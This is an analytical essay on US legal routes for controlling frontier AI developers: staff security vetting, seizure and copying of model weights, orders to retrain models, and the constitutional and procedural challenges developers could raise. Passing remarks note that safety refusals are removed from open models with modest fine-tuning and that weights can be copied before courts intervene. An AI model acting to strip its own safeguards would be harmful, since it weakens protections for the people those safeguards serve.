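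Vetting staff through background checks for security risks would let the government influence who works on advanced models without forcing anyone to work. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* found that leading developers' public security plans fell short, and that Google DeepMind's would not protect some dangerous models from insiders. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls the security of leading developers a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

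A presidential memorandum in June 2026 offered AI companies help with vetting staff. Just Security's article proposes checks that depend on what an employee can do. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared against government watch lists. Those who test unreleased models for hacking or weapons risks would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including continuous monitoring.

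Investigating individual staff is much better than barring foreigners, which administration officials had reportedly considered before the industry objected. A citizen with large debts may be a greater risk than a Canadian with none. But if an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone, California law lets that person ask for a copy of the report, which could reveal what investigators know about foreign spies. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation.

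That would solve the company's problem but could leave a rejected researcher worse off than a defense contractor's employee, who can usually get a hearing. It would also be easy to abuse. An official angry with a developer could delay vetting its best people, and the company might be unable to show that the reasons were unrelated to security. Any such system would need an appeal to someone outside the agency that made the recommendation.

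### What a seizure would yield without willing staff

Organizations can run a model without help from the people who trained it, as companies all over the world do with openly published models. An agency with a leading developer's weights would need a lot of chips, and some time to replace the developer's own software, but a competent contractor could probably do the job.

The agency could probably change the model too. In jhallard's scenario, the government has to force the developer to produce a version without refusals, and the work takes twice as long because the staff resent it. But outside researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from openly published models with a modest amount of extra training. The agency's version might be less reliable than one the developer made. That would matter for a weapon or a military network, but the agency's version would be good enough for many other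 uses.

Staff matter most for training the next model. jhallard describes experiments that succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and disappointing training runs that take intricate work to understand. Much of the knowledge needed for this work is unwritten and held by teams as well as individuals. Meta reportedly offered some researchers from rival developers tens of millions of dollars each, but it was not back among the leading developers by early 2026, when jhallard was writing. If well-paid volunteers struggled in a new setting, people pressured into working would probably do worse.

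The government would also struggle to tell when staff were holding back. They might stop working late, answer messages slowly, or write careful memos instead of fixing problems. When coal miners slow down, the drop in output is visible, but nobody knows exactly how good a new AI model would have been if its developers had worked harder. The government could use a subpoena to make researchers answer questions about past experiments, but that wouldn't make them think of better ones.

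jhallard's account comes from working at a leading developer, not from measurements, and automation may be weakening it. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. But jhallard calls it an open question whether AI can also replace the core researchers and alignment teams. The last 50 people in the building might keep enormous leverage indefinitely, or the number who can't be replaced might keep shrinking faster than anyone expects.

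For now, an agency without the original staff could probably keep a seized model running and use it to write a great deal of software, but it would still be short of people who know which research ideas to pursue. This gap in expertise may shrink quickly because, as researchers hand more work to AI agents, they leave a written record of their instructions, failed attempts and reasons for changing course. An agency that seized those records along with the weights might recover some of the know-how that used to exist only in people's heads.

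jhallard therefore thinks the government may do best to wait. A developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under pressure, whereas one with 15 executives and mostly automated research would look more like an ordinary defense contractor. Officials have long experience of pressuring executives, who can face prison under the plant-seizure laws if they refuse an order. But the same automation would make the developer's models more powerful in the meantime, and a government that was already worried about them might not be willing to wait.

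## Constitutional objections and review by the courts

A developer challenging one of these orders would usually argue first that no statute authorizes it, because judges prefer to settle a case without deciding constitutional questions. That argument alone may defeat the order. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) predicts that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit system for AI models if it had no plausible basis in a statute. Constitutional objections matter most when a statute seems to authorize the order. The developer could then argue that the order restricts or compels speech, that the government gave the company no fair chance to respond, or that officials were punishing the company for its views.

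### Source code and model weights

In the 1990s the government required a license to export strong encryption software, and it treated posting the software online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. The panel found that cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely and check one another's work, which made the code expressive. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

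Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also held that the government can regulate what code does if the rule passes intermediate scrutiny, meaning it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The decision is still a precedent in Ohio and three nearby states.

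Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, took a narrower view in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about computer files for 3D-printing guns. She held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone claiming its protection must show that the regulated use of the code communicates ideas. The publisher lost because its complaint did not explain what its files communicated, or to whom. In August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when code is speech.

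Model weights fit Krause's test poorly because nobody reads them to learn what a colleague thinks, whereas engineers read and discuss the code that trains a model. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and write that the *Bernstein* court denied object code protection. But that court expressed no opinion on object code, as Krause points out. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York treated even object code as speech when programmers shared it with one another, though it upheld the restriction in that case. The comparison therefore helps the government less than Mark and Scher suggest.

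A developer could argue that model weights can be speech even though nobody can read them, just as a film on a DVD is speech although nobody can read the disc's data. The government would answer that a DVD holds a finished work, while weights are used to produce answers that nobody has written yet. Whether weights are speech may therefore depend on whether the model's answers are speech. The argument is strongest for published weights, because researchers study them and build on them.

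Even a favorable ruling on the speech argument would do little to stop an agency from taking a copy of the weights, since the developer could still speak and publish freely. The argument is more useful against a ban on releasing a model or an order to keep silent.

### What a model writes

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the judge did let the company assert its users' right to receive the output. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) notes that the case settled without a definitive answer. No appeals court seems to have decided the question since.

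Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects AI output because of both the public's right to receive information and the developer's right to editorial control. He bases the second right on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expressive. Bartholdi sees the same kind of choice in selecting training data, setting objectives and writing guardrails. But in a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves such judgments to an AI tool. A developer would have a better claim for a rule it deliberately trained into a model than for behavior it never intended.

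Users have a simpler argument, because an American could claim a right to read a model's answers without a court deciding whether a model can be a speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The readers had a right to receive it, whatever rights the foreign senders had. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which the free-speech group filed in the Garcia case, warns that without First Amendment protection the government could control almost everything AI systems tell people. A president could, for instance, forbid models to criticize the president.

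Because of that danger, courts will probably protect most of the text that models write for people to read. They are much less likely to protect a model's actions, such as breaking into a network or steering a drone. The government would argue that its orders concern those actions, and in hacking cases it would often be right.

### *TikTok v. Garland* and deference on national security

A developer can lose even if a court accepts that an order restricts speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the 2024 law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law raised a First Amendment question. They applied intermediate scrutiny because the government could justify the law by the need to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users, a reason unrelated to what those users said. TikTok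 argued that China was unlikely to use the app for spying because it had better ways to get such data. The Court replied that the government's informed predictions about national security deserve substantial deference.

Government lawyers would cite that passage in any case about an AI model, but the comparison has limits. Congress had passed a law about TikTok after years of investigation, and the app's owner was subject to a foreign adversary's control. A cabinet secretary's letter to an American developer would rest on no such law and involve no such control. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow.

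Mark and Scher rely more on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue that the government could restrict the release of dangerous model weights on similar grounds, particularly if the weights might help someone make a biological weapon. But the Court also warned that national security does not justify "abdication of the judicial role". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted that warning when she ruled for Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

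### Research papers, gag orders and licenses

A developer's speech claim is strongest when the government forbids it to publish its own research, which is a prior restraint. To win, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A paper on cheaper training methods would fall far short of that test, but one with a working attack on the encryption banks use might meet it.

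Companies have less freedom to publish what they learn from the government. Twitter wanted to report exactly how many national security demands for user data it had received, but the FBI objected. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the government. A developer would therefore find it easier to publish a flaw it had discovered than to reveal a secret order from an agency.

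A licensing system for new models would be easier to defend than a flat ban on publishing. Mark and Scher argue that courts would accept one, even if models count as speech, as long as it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and required the government to justify each refusal. The June 2026 export letter to Anthropic had none of these safeguards. If a court decided that the letter restricted speech, the government would have trouble defending it.

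### Orders to retrain a model

No statute expressly authorizes officials to order changes to a model. The closest are the laws on compulsory orders for goods, such as the 1948 conscription law and the Defense Production Act. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, its rules under the Defense Production Act let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or an order from a buyer who will not accept the supplier's regular terms of sale. Sanctions law uses the broader words "direct and compel", but they apply only to property in which a foreigner has an interest. The plant-seizure laws might let an agency take over a facility and try to do the retraining itself.

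An order to drop a contract term is different from an order to retrain a model. Anthropic's two limits were only contract terms, so Hegseth's threat was partly about what the company had to agree to. Judge Lin protected Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon, but EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) points out that she did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers can use its technology are themselves speech.

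The nearest precedent for compelled retraining is a 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI. In February, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock the iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino. Apple argued that making its engineers write code was compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case in March, before the court ruled on that argument.

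If the government ordered a developer to remove a model's refusals, it would argue that the order regulated a product. Regulators can require a carmaker to change its brakes even if engineers must write software to do it. Government lawyers would also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court let Congress require universities that take federal money to give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court held that the law regulated what the schools did, not what they said. The lawyers would add that people would not mistake a model's answers on a classified network for the opinions of the company that trained it.

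The developer would argue that a model produces language, and that changing its behavior means writing examples and instructions about how it should respond. It would cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the sites would be her own expression. The developer would say that a company that has written down the values it wants its model to have can likewise refuse to write a message it rejects.

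The government has the better argument when an order changes a function, such as recognizing a target in a photograph, but the developer does when an order prescribes opinions, such as what a public chatbot must say about an election. Removing refusals from a military model is closer to changing a function, and a court would probably treat such an order as a rule about a product. An order to add safeguards would usually be even easier to defend on that ground, as long as it targeted dangerous tasks rather than unpopular views.

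### Notice and secret evidence

The Fifth Amendment also requires fair procedure when the government deprives a company of its property or liberty. The leading national security case is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, some near restricted Navy airspace. President Barack Obama ordered it to sell them. The law barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that they could still review the procedure. It ruled that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence against it, and a chance to respond before the president decided. Ralls gave up the wind farms in a settlement the following year.

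The D.C. Circuit (2026) applied similar principles in August to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. As Lin describes the decision, the government has to show a particular need for speed to justify acting without notice, and a general appeal to national security is not enough. One example of such a need is the risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money abroad.

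Advance notice could have made a difference to Anthropic. The Pentagon's memo on the company relied mainly on the belief that it could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In the order, Lin called this a basic misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have corrected. The government later stopped defending that belief. The D.C. Circuit, however, considered the lack of notice harmless in its own Anthropic case.

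A developer would have a weaker claim to advance notice of an order if a public model were helping people break into networks at the time. The developer would still have a good claim to a prompt hearing after the order took effect.

None of this gives a company the right to see classified evidence. A judge can read it in private, and the company may get at most an unclassified summary. The government offered the Supreme Court classified evidence about TikTok, but the Court did not rely on it. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that choice in a separate opinion, since TikTok's lawyers could not have responded to evidence they had not seen. Classified evidence could be decisive in an AI case, because the dispute may be about a test that only the government has run.

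### Retaliation

An otherwise lawful order can violate the First Amendment if officials issued it to punish criticism. Under the test Lin applied, the company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. The government must then prove that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

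The government gets more leeway when choosing suppliers, because courts then weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that this test did not apply, because banning Anthropic from all federal work and telling military contractors to avoid it went far beyond ending a contract. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

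Retaliation claims depend heavily on what officials write down. Judge Lin had evidence of insulting public posts and a memo that complained about Anthropic's statements to the press. She distinguished a 2026 appeals court decision upholding an executive order that affected federal employees' unions, because that order contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate basis in national security. The judges in Anthropic's other case concluded that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term.

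Anthropic could plausibly have made a similar retaliation claim about the June export letter, but it would have been hard to win. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. But Amazon's warning about the model gave the government a separate reason to act, and the Commerce Department, not Hegseth's department, had sent the letter.

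### Which court can hear the case

A company normally challenges a federal order under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets judges set aside agency decisions that are unreasonable or contrary to law. The 2018 export control act exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from that kind of review. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to order Commerce to take Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, off its trade blacklist, holding that the company had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and specific command in the statute. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass" because they rarely succeed.

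A challenge to the June letter might have met even that standard, because one of the sections the letter cited requires an interagency process that seems not to have taken place. Constitutional claims also remain available. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a CIA employee fired for being gay, the Supreme Court held that Congress must speak very clearly if it wants to keep such claims out of court. A developer could also disobey an export order and defend itself when the government sought penalties, but its executives would risk prison on an untested argument.

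Claims for compensation usually go to a different court. An owner who wants more than $10,000 for a taking must sue in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, which has only limited power to issue injunctions. That court can't hear a claim if the owner already has a suit over the same facts pending in another court. A developer that first asks a district court to stop a seizure may therefore have to finish that case before it can seek payment. The developer has six years from the taking to file its compensation claim.

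The two claims also conflict, because a company seeking an injunction argues that the government had no authority to act, while a company seeking compensation generally has to accept that it did. In the *Monsanto* case on pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a judge should not block an authorized taking of trade secrets when the owner can sue for compensation later. To stop an agency from copying its weights, a developer would therefore need to show that the copying was unauthorized or violated a constitutional right other than the right to compensation.

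### Emergency injunctions

A judge can temporarily block a government action within hours by issuing a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended. A preliminary injunction lasts longer, often until the case ends. To get either order, a company must show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that fairness to both sides and the public interest favor granting it.

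National security weighs heavily in that last comparison. The leading case on the standard, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), concerned Navy sonar exercises that could injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the exercises because it gave great weight to naval officers' judgment about the training they needed.

Losing money usually does not count as irreparable harm, because the party that loses the case can repay it. But the government is immune from most claims for business losses caused by an unlawful order, and some courts treat unrecoverable losses as irreparable. Losing a trade secret is a stronger example of irreparable harm. A developer facing the disclosure of its weights should meet this part of the test fairly easily, unless the judge decides that later compensation would be enough.

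### Hours to comply, weeks to get a ruling

The government can usually act much faster than a court can rule for the company.

| Government action | Time before it took effect | Time until a judge ruled for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of the steel mills, 1952 | Hours | 22 days |
| Freeze on the KindHearts charity, 2006 | None | Three and a half years |
| Government-wide ban on Anthropic, February 2026 | Three days from Hegseth's ultimatum | 27 days |
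| Export letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None | No ruling; Commerce withdrew the last controls after 18 days |

Courts can act quickly. A judge heard the steel companies' first request within a day of the seizure, though he denied it. Anthropic sued ten days after the February ban and won an injunction 17 days later. Judge Lin paused the injunction for seven days so that the government could seek an emergency appeal, according to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*. The government appealed but never asked for an emergency stay.

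A large developer can survive having its model offline for a few extra weeks, though the delay is expensive, because it can turn the model back on if it wins in court. Copying the weights is harder to reverse. Even a very large model's weights fit on a handful of drives, so an agency could have a copy before the developer's lawyers finish their first filing.

The developer's chance to go to court before the weights are copied depends on who has to make the copy. If the agency needs the developer to hand over the weights, the developer can delay for a few hours while it asks a judge for a restraining order, though it risks penalties if the agency's order turns out to be valid. If the model is already on a military network, or a cloud company holds the weights and can access an unencrypted copy, the agency may not need the developer, which might learn about the copy only afterward.

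A victory in the trial court might also not last. In 2025 the Supreme Court granted most of the administration's emergency requests to pause lower courts' rulings. If a higher court paused an injunction for even one day, the agency could make its copy, and the rest of the appeal could no longer prevent it.

A developer's lawyers should therefore ask for more than a ban on copying. They could propose that the company keep the weights, or place an encrypted copy with a neutral custodian, until all appeals are over. They could also offer to run the model for the agency in the meantime, which would make it harder for the government to claim that it could not wait. That offer would not help a company that objects to the work itself.

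If the agency already had the weights, a judge could order it to return or delete them and require officials to swear they had complied. The judge could also forbid the agency to use models it had trained on the original model's answers. But the company would first have to find out that those models existed, and the agency might say their existence was classified.
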